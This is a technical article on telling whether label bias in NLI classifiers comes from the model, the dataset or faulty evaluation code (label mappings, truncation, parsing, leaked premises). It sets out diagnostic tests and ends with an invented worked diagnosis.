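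One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original annotators chose entailment by three votes to two, but 93 of 100 new annotators chose neutral. A model that answers "neutral" agrees with nearly all the new annotators, yet the benchmark counts its answer as a missed entailment.

Such errors may be more common in one direction than the other, so they may not cancel out in the totals. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that the changes in ChaosNLI occur more often between entailment and neutral than between other labels. It also finds that annotators lean towards neutral when it's unclear whether the two sentences describe the same thing, as in the example of the two boats. A model trained under a different convention could therefore seem to misuse neutral.

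Even unbiased voting can make a model appear to favour one label. Suppose that on each of 100 items, 55% of people would say neutral and 45% entailment. The majority of five random votes would then be neutral on about 59 of the items. A model that predicted these percentages perfectly and always chose the likelier label would answer neutral on all 100, so it would appear to overuse neutral by 41 points. This is the SICK effect on a smaller scale, since always choosing the likelier label exaggerates a small majority.

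Changed labels have a limited effect on a whole benchmark. If all the changed labels in MNLI had moved from entailment to neutral, a model that followed the new majority would show a neutral surplus of about five points. On a subset chosen for difficulty, the surplus could be over 30 points. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses ChaosNLI but avoids this problem by comparing a model's probabilities with the full spread of human votes instead of a single gold label.

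### Evidence that a skew belongs to the dataset

If a dataset's items cause a skew towards one label, unrelated models should show the same skew. This happened with FarsTail, a Persian dataset that Amirkhani and colleagues built from exam questions. Their six best models, which ranged from word matchers to BERT, all did best on neutral and worst on contradiction, which they mostly confused with entailment. In the test set, the premise contains 68% of the hypothesis's words for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 38% for neutral. A classifier given only a measure of word similarity reproduced much of the pattern, doing well on neutral and close to chance on contradiction.

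However, all six models were trained on FarsTail, so they could have learned the same bias from it. The four models in the HANS study, all trained on MNLI, also tended to predict entailment. Agreement between models is better evidence about the test items when the models were trained on different data.

Rebuilding the items is a more direct check. Saxon and colleagues tested a dataset in which people had edited existing pairs to fit a different label. A hypothesis-only model scored 39%, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The small training set (8,300 pairs) probably isn't the main reason for the low score, because a hypothesis-only model reached 55% on FarsTail with even fewer pairs. Artetxe and colleagues wrote a Spanish test set from scratch, and training on translated text brought no clear gain on it, as one would expect if the problem lay in translated items.

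Deleting the easy items is less reliable. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a clue that the label is entailment or neutral.

Reweighting keeps all the items but counts the over-represented ones less. This fits the view in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) that artefacts can come from selection bias, where some combinations of wording and label are too common in the sample. For MNLI hypotheses containing "any", weighting contradictions by about 0.47 and the other labels by about 2.2 would reduce contradictions to a third of the weighted total.

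Reweighting the test data has a different effect from reweighting the training data. Weighting Tsuchiya's SICK test items so that each label counts equally lowers the model's accuracy from 57% to 33%, but the model still answers "neutral" more than 99% of the time. It learned this skew from the training data, so only retraining on reweighted data would remove it. A skew that disappears when the test items are reweighted comes from the test set, and one that disappears only after retraining comes from the training set. If the skew remains after both, either the weights didn't account for the feature responsible or the cause lies outside the data.

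## Which preprocessing and scoring faults look like label bias?

A skew may come from the evaluation code rather than from the model or the items, in which case it is a preprocessing artefact. Some faults in the code lower accuracy so much that anyone would notice. Others leave a plausible score and a confusion matrix in which the model appears to prefer one label.

### Label mappings that don't match

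A dataset and a model may number the labels differently. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SNLI* lists entailment as 0, neutral as 1 and contradiction as 2, and MNLI uses the same order. Several public models reverse it, with contradiction as 0 and entailment as 2. For these models, code that compares the numbers directly will count a correct "entailment" as an error.

Neither label order is wrong in itself. In *id2label and label2id are incompatible with multi_nli dataset*, a user suggested changing a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model's label mapping to match the dataset. The reply was that the model had learned the labels in its existing order, so the change would have put the wrong names on its outputs.

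Lightrun's *label list in MNLI dataset*, a copy of a bug report, shows that Hugging Face's datasets library listed the MNLI labels as entailment, neutral, contradiction, while its transformers library listed them as contradiction, entailment, neutral. If a model learns the second order and the scoring code assumes the first, the code reads entailment predictions as neutral, neutral predictions as contradiction, and contradiction predictions as entailment.

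These faults produce recognisable numerical patterns. Suppose the test set is balanced, the model labels a fraction *a* of each class correctly, and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels, so each wrong label gets (1 − a)/2 of that class's examples.

If the mapping swaps entailment and contradiction, the neutral items still score *a*. An entailment item now counts as right only if the model mistook it for a contradiction, which happens at a rate of (1 − a)/2, and the same holds in reverse for contradictions. The overall accuracy is therefore

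[a + (1 − a)/2 + (1 − a)/2] / 3 = 1/3

If the label mapping swaps any two labels, an excellent model and a poor one both score 33%, because the model's true accuracy, *a*, cancels out. If the mapping rotates all three labels, an item counts as right only when the model makes one particular error, so the measured accuracy is (1 − *a*)/2.

| Mapping | Accuracy | Accuracy if a = 84% | Entailment, neutral, contradiction if a = 84% |
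|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | a | 84% | 84%, 84%, 84% |
| Entailment and contradiction swapped | 1/3 | 33% | 8%, 84%, 8% |
| All three rotated | (1 − a)/2 | 8% | 8%, 8%, 8% |

TextAttack's public BERT model *bert-base-uncased-MNLI* has no description on its page, so users can't look up its label order there. chromeNLP (2022) published a copy with a corrected label mapping, *textattack_bert_base_MNLI_fixed*. According to the copy's Hugging Face page, accuracy on the MNLI genres not seen in training was 7% before the fix and 84.44% after it. By the formulas above, a model with 84.44% accuracy would score 7.8% if all three labels were rotated and 33% if two were swapped, so the original mapping had almost certainly rotated all three.

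A score of 7% is strong evidence of a fault because it is far below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Only a model that can usually tell the classes apart could be wrong so consistently. In *MNLI Inference on a fine-tuned model from hub*, Ali93H reported the same figure of about 7% after running several public models through a standard evaluation script that worked normally on two other tasks. A reply traced the problem to the script, which needed a special mode for MNLI.

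A swap is easier to misread, since a score of one third looks like failed training. chord, in *Got random accuracy*, got a chance-level score from TextAttack's RoBERTa model and about 80% after exchanging 0 and 2 in the gold labels. So two models from the same publisher seem to need different corrections. In *Why are some NLI models giving logits in opposite positions to expected labels?*, the same exchange raised a model's accuracy on the English part of XNLI from 33% to 99%. (A score of 99% is so far above the usual range that the model had probably trained on the test items.)

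akshat-suwalka, in *Small Doubt*, posted a full table of results for a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI. It got 4% of the entailment items right, 81% of the neutral items and 3% of the contradictions, or 29% overall. Judging by these accuracies alone, the model strongly favours neutral. But its precision on neutral was 82%, which means that it gave that label to about a third of the items, as it should. The overall score is a little below 33% because models confuse entailment and contradiction with neutral more often than with each other.

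Undoing the swap using the table's figures gives an accuracy of about 86%. A single pair could also have revealed the problem. The code printed an entailment probability of 99.9% for the premise "I do not love you" and the hypothesis "I love you". The reply to the post recommended a function that renumbers the dataset's labels to match the names stored with the model. This works only if those names are correct.

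### Why a wrong mapping can't create a preference

A wrong mapping only renames the predictions. If it turns label k into label π(k), the predicted share of π(k) is the model's original share of k. The three shares therefore keep their sizes, and an even split stays even. If one label has half of all the predictions after the mapping, one of the model's raw outputs has half of them too.

An error in the label mapping can still make the model seem to favour the wrong label. The invented model from the section on per-class accuracy labels 450 of 900 items entailment, 222 neutral and 228 contradiction. If the mapping swapped entailment and contradiction, the model would seem to overuse contradiction just as heavily, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to 27%.

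This argument applies to the predicted shares themselves, not to the gap between predicted and true shares when the test set is unbalanced. GLUE's diagnostic set is 42% entailment and 23% contradiction, so a perfect model with those two labels swapped would seem to underpredict entailment by 19 points.

The argument also requires the three labels to stay separate. Suppose a BERT model answers "entailment" on 93% of HANS, but the scoring code swaps entailment with contradiction and then merges contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment". The model then appears to answer "non-entailment" on at least 93% of the items, which is the opposite of the usual HANS result.

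### Merging neutral and contradiction

McCoy and colleagues gave HANS only two labels because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart in its sentence pairs. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, so "The actor helped the judge" could be labeled neutral. But a reader would normally assume that the actor didn't, which would make it a contradiction.

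Merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment changes chance performance. A model that guesses at random among three labels gets 33% of the entailment items right and 67% of the non-entailment items. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) note this in *Generalization in NLI* and report the average of the two accuracies, which is 50% for a random guesser. On HANS, that average equals the overall accuracy because the two halves are equally large, but random guessing still scores higher on the non-entailment half.

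Merging tilts predictions towards non-entailment, whereas most models tested on HANS predict entailment too often. So merging can't explain the HANS results, and it may even make the preference for entailment look slightly weaker than it is.

The scoring rule could matter more. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest score and then converted neutral and contradiction to non-entailment. They could instead have added the neutral and contradiction probabilities and compared the sum with the entailment probability. For a pair with 45% entailment, 30% neutral and 25% contradiction, the first rule gives entailment and the second gives non-entailment.

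The two rules disagree only when entailment has the highest probability but less than half of the total. Both rules predict entailment when its probability is above 50%, and neither does when another label has the highest probability. McCoy and colleagues found little difference between the rules because their models almost always gave more than 50% to a single label.

They also merged the labels before training, so the models learned only two. This made about two thirds of the training pairs non-entailment, which should push a model towards that label when it is unsure. Even so, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items fell from 16% to 4% for lexical overlap, and rose only from 16% to 20% for constituents. Averaged over the three heuristics, BERT's share of entailment answers rose from about 93% to 95%. SPINN improved slightly, with the largest gain on subsequences, from 6% to 14%. None of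 the four models got more than 20% of the non-entailment items right for any heuristic.

A mistake in merging could still make a model appear to prefer entailment. Data loaders such as AllenNLP's *snli* have an option, off by default, to merge the labels. If the code merges the gold labels but not the predictions, "neutral" and "contradiction" never match "non-entailment". Even a perfect model would then get 100% on entailment and 0% on everything else, although its raw predictions would be balanced. The HANS study can't have had this fault, since BERT got half the items right for one non-entailment template.

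### Items without a gold label

In the Hugging Face version of SNLI, pairs without a gold label are labeled −1. Its page includes an instruction to filter them out before training, but some users don't expect them, as the thread *The Test dataset Has Some unlabel(-1) items* shows. According to *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020), filtering leaves 9,842 of the 10,000 validation items and 9,824 of the 10,000 test items.

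If the unlabelled items stay in the validation set, each of the 158 counts as an error, because no model outputs −1. This lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points and favours no label. The effect is uneven if the code converts numbers to names with the Python list "entailment, neutral, contradiction". Position −1 is the last entry in a Python list, so every unlabelled item becomes a contradiction. The validation set has only 3,278 real contradictions, so if a model labelled 90% of those and none of the false ones as contradictions, its accuracy on contradictions would drop to 86%, and it would seem to underuse the label slightly.

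### Truncated texts

BERT and many of its successors accept at most 512 tokens, and software often truncates longer inputs without warning. SNLI's inputs fit easily, since its premises average 14 tokens and its hypotheses 8, but documents can exceed the limit.

If the software truncates the joined sequence from the end, it removes the hypothesis first. Once the whole hypothesis is gone, the model sees only the premise and gives the same answer for every hypothesis paired with it. A complete SNLI set pairs one premise with three hypotheses, one for each label, so the model would get exactly one of the three right regardless of its answer. Its predictions could easily be concentrated on one label, but which one would depend on the model.

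Other settings shorten the premise instead and may remove the sentence that decides the label. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) measured this kind of loss by placing short passages with known answers at different points in long documents. They tested Laya, a small encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya is not an NLI model, but it also reads everything as one sequence, and its default version cuts whatever exceeds 512 tokens.

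When the software had cut off the decisive passage, the released model was right 26.4% of the time, compared with 27.0% for random guessing. On documents that contained no evidence, it gave the same answer to a three-way sentiment question 91% of the time, and a fine-tuned version gave one answer every time. The versions defaulted to different answers. The released model's average confidence was 0.57 whether or not the software had cut the decisive passage, so confidence would not have revealed the problem.

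These answers look like an extreme label bias, and in a sense they are one. They also concentrated on one label when the window was large enough to hold the entire evidence-free document, so the concentration is the model's response to irrelevant text. Truncation only makes that response appear on items that should have contained evidence. Ordinary tests would have missed the truncation problem because none of the original test texts was long enough for the software to cut.

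Truncating the premise can also make a sound model look biased, because neutral is the right answer when the premise contains nothing relevant to the hypothesis. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) replaced the premises of 279 pairs with the unrelated statement "Right adjoints preserve limits", and four language models correctly labelled nearly all the hypotheses neutral. If truncation had removed the relevant text instead, scoring those answers against the gold labels for the full premises would have shown a large surplus of neutral predictions.

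If truncation causes a skew, the skew should appear only in the items the software shortened. A skew that grows with length is weaker evidence of truncation, since long texts are also harder. On *DocNLI* (2021), a dataset with document-length texts, Longformer did worse than RoBERTa even though Longformer can read 4,096 tokens and RoBERTa only 512.

Selecting relevant sentences from the premise beforehand doesn't necessarily help, because the selection can drop the sentence that determines the label. In *SemEval-2023 Task 7*, a competition on clinical trial reports, systems that selected evidence first did not do significantly better than systems that used the whole premise.

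### Exchanged or unseparated texts

Entailment has a direction. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the reverse pair is neutral. If the code swaps premise and hypothesis, a good model should stop predicting entailment for most entailed pairs. It should still label contradictions as contradictions and most neutral pairs as neutral.

The SNLI dataset card can lead readers to make this mistake because it describes label 0 as the hypothesis entailing the premise, when the label actually means that the premise entails the hypothesis.

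In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) swapped the premise and hypothesis on purpose to test six older models. The table gives test accuracies for three of them, scored with the original labels.

| Model | Entailment, normal → exchanged | Neutral, normal → exchanged | Contradiction, normal → exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 88% → 9% | 80% → 71% | 86% → 68% |
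| ESIM | 88% → 32% | 80% → 72% | 86% → 70% |
| ADV | 85% → 86% | 71% → 51% | 75% → 65% |

For InferSent and ESIM, the result looks like a strong bias against entailment. On balanced data, ESIM's overall accuracy would fall from 85% to 58%, which is not low enough to immediately suggest a bug. Most of the entailment answers the models no longer give would have been wrong for the exchanged pairs anyway.

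ADV, a model trained with extra examples based on logical rules, kept its accuracy on entailment when the premise and hypothesis were swapped. It apparently predicts "entailment" in both directions, so a normal entailment score doesn't prove that the code has them in the right order. Accuracy on contradiction dropped, which shows that the models' predictions for that label aren't fully symmetric. Prompted language models have a milder form of this problem. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, about a tenth of their contradictions changed label after the swap.

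The code can also fail to mark where the premise ends. BERT's tokenizer adds a separator token between the premise and hypothesis when it receives them as a pair, as in akshat-suwalka's code. If the code joins them into one string first, nothing marks where the hypothesis begins, and word overlap between the two is harder to use.

A related fault can remove the hypothesis altogether. The code chord posted looks up the names of the two text columns and passes only the first text if it finds no second name. If the second name were missing from the lookup table, the model would receive only the premises.

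Omitting the separator between premise and hypothesis should lower accuracy, but which label the model predicts more often depends on how that particular model responds to inputs unlike its training data. By contrast, swapping the premise and hypothesis should shift answers from entailment to neutral in any model that takes the direction of entailment into account.

### Answers the parser can't read

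Prompted language models answer in words, and a parser has to turn each answer into a label. When the parser fails, some programs record a default label. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) assigned the negative class in such cases so that every setting had the same number of answers. There were only 25 failures across two models, so the choice hardly mattered.

Giving a default label to answers the parser can't read would matter a lot if there were many of them. If the parser fails on a fraction u of the answers, and a label has a share s of the rest, making that label the default raises its share to (1 − u)s + u. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of yes–no judgments, the parser failed on 7% of all answers but on 28.4% of those from Qwen3 30B. At a 28.4% failure rate, a model that divided its readable answers evenly among three labels would appear to give the default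 label 52% of the time.

Parsing failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the labels. Many of the unreadable answers in *AMEL* were conditional, beginning with words such as "This depends on". In NLI, such an answer would often mean neutral, so scoring unreadable answers as "contradiction" by default would mainly lower the neutral count. To handle the uncertainty, *AMEL* recalculates its results with all the unreadable answers assigned first in the most favourable way and then in the least.

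A lenient parser can also misread a model's answer. When an answer lacks the requested label field, the parser in *ScopeBench* (2026) searches the whole response for keywords. In NLI, a careless search would find "entailment" in "not entailment" and record the opposite label. *ScopeBench* marks answers that remain unresolved as unknown rather than assigning them a label. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is stricter and never infers a label from an explanation. It excludes parsing failures from precision and recall but includes them in the denominator for accuracy.

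Parsing errors probably rarely cause label bias when the prompt asks for only a label. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, collected 96,000 such answers from 32 models on three inference datasets, including samples of SNLI and MNLI, and only six were unreadable.

### A hypothesis-only model that probably saw the premise

Faulty code can also make a dataset look worse than it is. In *The Challenge of Debiasing NLI Models*, Phan trained ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, on full SNLI pairs and again on what were meant to be the hypotheses alone. The first model scored 89.69% and the second 89.40%. Phan concludes that a model can predict almost all of the labels from the hypotheses.

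Other hypothesis-only models, some of them much bigger, score between 63% and 72% on SNLI. Phan's two models also made nearly the same numbers of each kind of error.

| True label → predicted label | Full pairs | "Hypothesis only" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment → neutral | 221 | 233 |
| Entailment → contradiction | 66 | 67 |
| Neutral → entailment | 224 | 215 |
| Neutral → contradiction | 207 | 212 |
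| Contradiction → entailment | 66 | 67 |
| Contradiction → neutral | 231 | 241 |

The errors between entailment and contradiction are especially hard to explain. The second model labeled only 67 of about 3,300 entailed hypotheses as contradictions. Without the premise, a model often can't determine whether a sentence such as "A man is sleeping" is true or false of the scene.

Judging by these numbers alone, the premise probably reached the second model in both training and testing. A model trained without premises would not have learned to use them, and one trained with premises but tested without them would have scored much lower. Testing the first model twice by mistake would have given identical errors. Training the same full model twice usually gives small differences like these.

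Such a leak doesn't favour any label, but it can lead researchers to blame the dataset for a skew that has another cause. It also affects attempts at correction. Phan used the second model to find items whose hypotheses gave away the label and reduced their weight in training, which lowered accuracy to 89.09% at best. If that model could read the premises, its confidence showed only which items were easy, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether the method works.

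## Which tests separate a model's own bias from dataset and preprocessing effects?

Each of the nine tests below changes the model, the test items or the code and checks whether the skew changes too. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The code checks come first because a fault in the code can make all the later results meaningless. In the table, "dataset" means the test items. A skew that the model learned from its training data counts as the model's own.

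| Test | Result that points to the code | Result that points to the dataset | Result that points to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the published accuracy | Accuracy is far off | – | Accuracy matches, but one label is already overused |
| 2. Try all six label mappings | Another mapping scores far higher | – | All six score about 33% (collapsed model) |
| 3. Turn the tokens back into text | Text is missing, cut or in the wrong order | Gold labels don't fit the texts | – |
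| 4. Equalise the classes | – | The gap disappears | The gap remains |
| 5. Use random premises and blank inputs | Random premises change almost nothing | Accuracy stays well above 33% | Many answers are still "entailment" |
| 6. Cross two models with two pipelines | The skew follows the pipeline | All four combinations are skewed | The skew follows the model |
| 7. Split by word overlap and length | Only long items are skewed | – | Only high-overlap items are skewed (shortcut), or all groups are (constant preference) |
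| 8. Use matched pairs | – | The skew disappears | Both members of a pair get the same label |
| 9. Repeat with several seeds | – | Every run gets the same items wrong | The skew varies (this run) or persists (the training method) |

### Quick checks of the code and the class mix

A model's accuracy should match the published figure almost exactly if the weights and validation items are the same. A retrained model can differ more. In *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) retrained eight neural models on SNLI and scored 0.5 to 4.9 points below the published accuracies, partly because they used other datasets to decide when to stop training. A match shows that the code works for this validation set, but a new dataset may have longer texts or a different label order.

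A model's three outputs can be mapped to the three labels in six ways. On a given test, the accuracies under the six mappings add up to 200%, because each cell of the confusion matrix counts as correct under exactly two of them. If the right mapping scores 84%, the other five average 23%, so the right one is easy to spot. A collapsed model, which predicts the same label for every example, scores 33% under all six on balanced data, whereas a good model with two labels swapped scores 33% under the wrong mapping but much higher under the right one. The test is worth repeating on the new dataset, since its labels may have a different order.

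Hugging Face's *Debugging the training pipeline* recommends decoding the token IDs back into text and checking all the model's other inputs. For NLI, the premise and hypothesis should be complete and in the right order, with a separator between them, and the gold label should fit the pair. If a fault affects a fraction f of the items, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random items is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Reading 20 items gives a 99.7% chance of seeing a fault that affects a quarter of the data, but only a 64% chance of seeing one that affects 5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 items.

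An analyst can equalise the classes using only the saved predictions, by drawing the same number of items for each gold label and recomputing the share of predictions each label receives. If a gap between the shares disappears, it came from the class mix. An uneven mix can also hide a model's preference for a label, in which case the gap appears only after resampling.

### Random premises

Shuffling the premises breaks the link between each pair and its gold label, so a model that relies on inference should get only about a third of a balanced set right. Tan, Shen and colleagues tried this on SNLI in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019). ESIM's accuracy fell from 88% to 40.5%. The accuracy of a simpler model that encodes each sentence separately fell only from 70% to 50%, so the simpler model relied more on clues in the hypotheses.

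One way to detect a preference for entailment is to count how often the model predicts entailment for pairs of unrelated sentences, which it should rarely do. This test is poor at detecting a preference for neutral or contradiction, because the right label for two unrelated sentences depends on whether they are supposed to describe the same scene.

Some random premises entail the hypothesis. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the names in each premise but replaced the rest with a random phrase that fitted those names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis stayed "George Bush is a politician from Texas". When they checked the new pairs by hand, 86.6% were not entailed, 9.6% were entailed and 3.8% were unclear. Even a perfect model would answer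 "entailment" about a tenth of the time on such a set, so it is important to label a sample by hand.

A narrower version removes only the evidence that decides the label. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested this on *INFOTABS*, a dataset whose premises are tables of facts, by deleting the table rows needed to judge each hypothesis, which makes "neutral" the right answer. But the model kept its answer or switched to the opposite one in 76% of the cases where it had answered "entailment" and 79% of those where it had answered "contradiction".

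### Blank inputs

Blank inputs are meant to show which label a model favours without evidence, but the choice of blank can also favour a label. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that putting "N/A" in both text slots pushed a prompted language model towards entailment, perhaps because "N/A" does follow from "N/A". *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) also found that fixed placeholders have label biases, and that random words from the dataset's subject area gave a better estimate of the model's bias.

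In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe a further problem with fine-tuned classifiers. If a model never saw blanked-out text in training, its answer to such text depends heavily on the random seed and the training settings. They added copies of the training examples with at least half of the words removed, which made the models more robust to such inputs but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. This requires retraining, so the results don't directly apply to the original model. A blank-input result is only weak evidence unless it holds across several kinds of blank and several seeds.

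A gentler test damages the text without removing it. Bhargava and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped characters in 30% of the content words of MNLI training pairs on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailment and fell by 8 to 29 on contradiction, so both models seemed to default to entailment when the evidence was weak. The damaged pairs still shared many words, so the overlap shortcut or a constant preference for entailment could explain the result.

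### Two models and two pipelines

This test requires a second model and a second evaluation program, ideally written by someone else with different libraries. The analyst runs both models through both programs and compares the share of predictions that go to the favoured label in each of the four runs. If the first program gives 60% for both models and the second gives 35% for both, the fault is in the code. If one model gets 60% from both programs and the other gets 35% from both, the skew comes from the model with 60%. If all four shares are high, the dataset is the most likely cause, but the models may also have learned the same skew from shared training data.

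The effect of the training program may depend on the model. Bhargava and colleagues trained several models on MNLI, both with Hugging Face's standard training program and with one they wrote themselves.

| Model | MNLI, standard program | MNLI, own program | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.7% | 84.0% | 54.0% | 69% |
| BERT-large | 85.9% | 86.5% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
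| RoBERTa-base | 87.5% | 87.5% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| ALBERT-large | 85.1% | 85.5% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

The choice of program changed the HANS score by 15 points for BERT-base but by almost nothing for ALBERT-large. The programs both trained and tested the models, so the final weights differed. Isolating the effect of the evaluation code requires running both programs' evaluations on the same weights.

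Testing a model on several datasets can help separate its own bias from dataset effects. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on SNLI and tested them on 14 other NLI datasets. A hypothesis-only model scored 66.9% on SNLI but averaged 45.8% on the others, below the 47.1% from always choosing the most common label, so the clues it had learned were largely specific to SNLI. A skew that persists across datasets made in different ways is more likely to come from the model.

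### Splits and matched pairs

Splitting the results by word overlap and length helps distinguish the overlap shortcut from truncation. The two features are related, since a long premise is more likely to contain any given word of the hypothesis, so it's best to split by both at once. The groups shouldn't be too small, because with 100 items the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 10 points either way.

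A clear difference between groups could still have another cause, such as harder items in one group. Matched pairs address this by changing the label while keeping the surface features nearly the same. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, built such pairs with verbs like "lend". In one premise, some overseas allies promise to "lend Italy some of their land". The entailed hypothesis only changes the word order, to "lend some of their land to Italy", while in the contradicted one the allies promise to lend Italy itself. BERT trained on MNLI got 99.9% of the entailed hypotheses right but only 2.3% of the contradicted ones. Both kinds have high word overlap with their premises, so this is strong evidence that the model wasn't using the difference in meaning.

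It also helps to compare edits that change the label with similar edits that don't. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* reports results for both on INFOTABS pairs originally labeled entailment or contradiction.

| Model | Original items | Edited, same label | Edited, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and hypothesis | 68.9% | 69.6% | 51.5% |
| Hypothesis only | 63.5% | 60.3% | 31.0% |

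The full model's accuracy fell by 18 points when the edits reversed the label, but did not fall when they left the label unchanged. The model had apparently relied on the form of the hypothesis for some of its correct answers.

Matched pairs can introduce artefacts too. If every edit that creates a contradiction adds "not", a model can label the pairs correctly from that word alone. Gardner and colleagues recommend that edits change the label about half the time, whichever words they affect. In a set of yes–no questions where edits changed the label at a median rate of 43%, most links between single words and labels disappeared. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the links were about as strong as before.

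### Several seeds

Retraining with different seeds usually takes the most compute of these tests, but only it can show whether a skew is typical of the training method or specific to one run. Three or five seeds give only a rough idea of the range. If the runs are independent, the chance that another run falls outside the range of the first n is 2/(n + 1), which is a half for three seeds and a third for five.

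Errors that every run makes can reveal problems with the dataset. McCoy and colleagues tested 100 BERT models on 9,815 MNLI validation items. All 100 models got the same 6,526 items right and the same 526 wrong. Some of the 526 have doubtful gold labels. For example, one hypothesis attributes a figure to "the report", and the gold label is entailment even though the premise never mentions a report. Other items are just hard, so the analyst has to read them to tell which errors come from bad labels.

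### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail on a challenge set because its training data lacked such examples or because it can't easily learn to handle them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They train the model a little further on a small number of challenge items, then test it on the remaining ones and on the original test set. There are three main outcomes:

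- **The model improves on the challenge set and keeps its original accuracy.** The original training data probably lacked such examples.
- **Neither accuracy changes.** The model itself probably has a weakness.
- **The original accuracy falls.** The two datasets conflict in some way, for example in their label proportions or artefacts.

Liu and colleagues applied this to two pre-BERT models, ESIM and DA, using five sets from the Stress Test. On the word-overlap and negation sets, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge accuracy with just 100 examples, with little effect on MNLI. Neither model improved much on misspelled text or very long premises. On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples and DA with 750, but both became much worse on MNLI.

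The successes may be less impressive than they look. The word-overlap set adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, so the models may only have learned to ignore that phrase. On the numerical set, three simple rules get 82% of the items right:

1. If neither text contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

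The method also needs a fairly even mix of labels. Every item in the Stress Test's antonym set is a contradiction, so a model could get them all right by always answering "contradiction".

Rozen and colleagues showed that a model can pass this test without learning the general skill. After they trained BERT on comparisons between numbers from 30 to 49, it did well on other examples in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, its accuracy was still below 70% after 20,000 training examples. A bug can also look like a weakness of the model. If the code cuts off the words that decide the label, training won't help.

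### A worked diagnosis

In this invented case, a test set has 3,000 items. Every premise comes with three hypotheses, one for each label, so each label is correct for 1,000 items. A classifier labels 1,860 items (62%) as entailment, which is 860 too many. Its overall accuracy is 61.7%.

The model scores 84.4% on its own validation set, where its published accuracy is 84.5%. It answers "entailment" for 38% of those items, but the correct share is 34%, so it may have a slight bias toward that label even on this set.

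On the new test set, the current label mapping scores 61.7% and the best of the other five scores 35.0%, so the current mapping is correct.

**Tokens.** The analyst reads 20 items and finds that five have no hypothesis. The program cuts every input after 128 tokens, which removes the hypotheses from 750 items. The model gives the same label to all three items that share a premise, and answers "entailment" for 690 of the 750. Raising the limit reduces that number to 390, which lowers the total number of "entailment" answers by 300 to 1,560 (52%). Accuracy rises to 71%.

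The classes are already equal in size. When hypotheses are paired with random premises, the model still answers "entailment" for 14% of the pairs, although a hand check of 200 pairs finds only three real entailments (1.5%). These pairs share few words, so word overlap is unlikely to be the only cause. The model answers "entailment" for empty inputs but "neutral" for random words from the dataset, so the analyst disregards the empty-input results.

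The corrected program and a separately written one both give 52% for this model and 36% for another, so the remaining skew seems to come mainly from the first model.

**Overlap and length.** Length makes little difference once the texts are complete, but overlap makes a large one.

| Word overlap | Entailment items labelled entailment | Other items labelled entailment | Surplus entailment answers |
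|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 297 of 300 (99%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 317 |
| Half to under full | 368 of 400 (92%) | 154 of 700 (22%) | 122 |
| Under half | 255 of 300 (85%) | 166 of 900 (18%) | 121 |

The shortcut probably doesn't explain all 317 surplus answers at full overlap, because the model overuses entailment in the other two groups too. Across those groups, it answers "entailment" for 89% of the entailment items and 20% of the others. At these rates, the full-overlap group would have 267 + 80 = 347 entailment answers instead of 617. The shortcut therefore accounts for about 270 answers, which leaves a surplus of 290.

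**Matched pairs.** The analyst takes 150 non-entailed items with full overlap and replaces some words in each hypothesis with synonyms. The gold labels stay the same, but the model now answers "entailment" on 39 items instead of 120. This is evidence that the overlap, rather than the difficulty of the items, caused the errors.

To check whether the other 290 come from a constant preference, the analyst subtracts the same amount from every entailment score. Subtracting 0.9 removes nearly all of the surplus in both lower-overlap groups, as expected if the preference is constant.

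Across five models retrained with different seeds, the surplus from the constant preference ranges from 8 to 11 points, and the share of non-entailed full-overlap items labeled entailment ranges from 58% to 86%. The strength of the shortcut therefore depends much more on the run than the constant preference does, which is fairly stable.

| Cause | Surplus entailment answers | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
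| Truncation | 300 | 10.0 |
| Overlap shortcut | 270 | 9.0 |
| Constant preference | 290 | 9.7 |
| **Total** | **860** | **28.7** |

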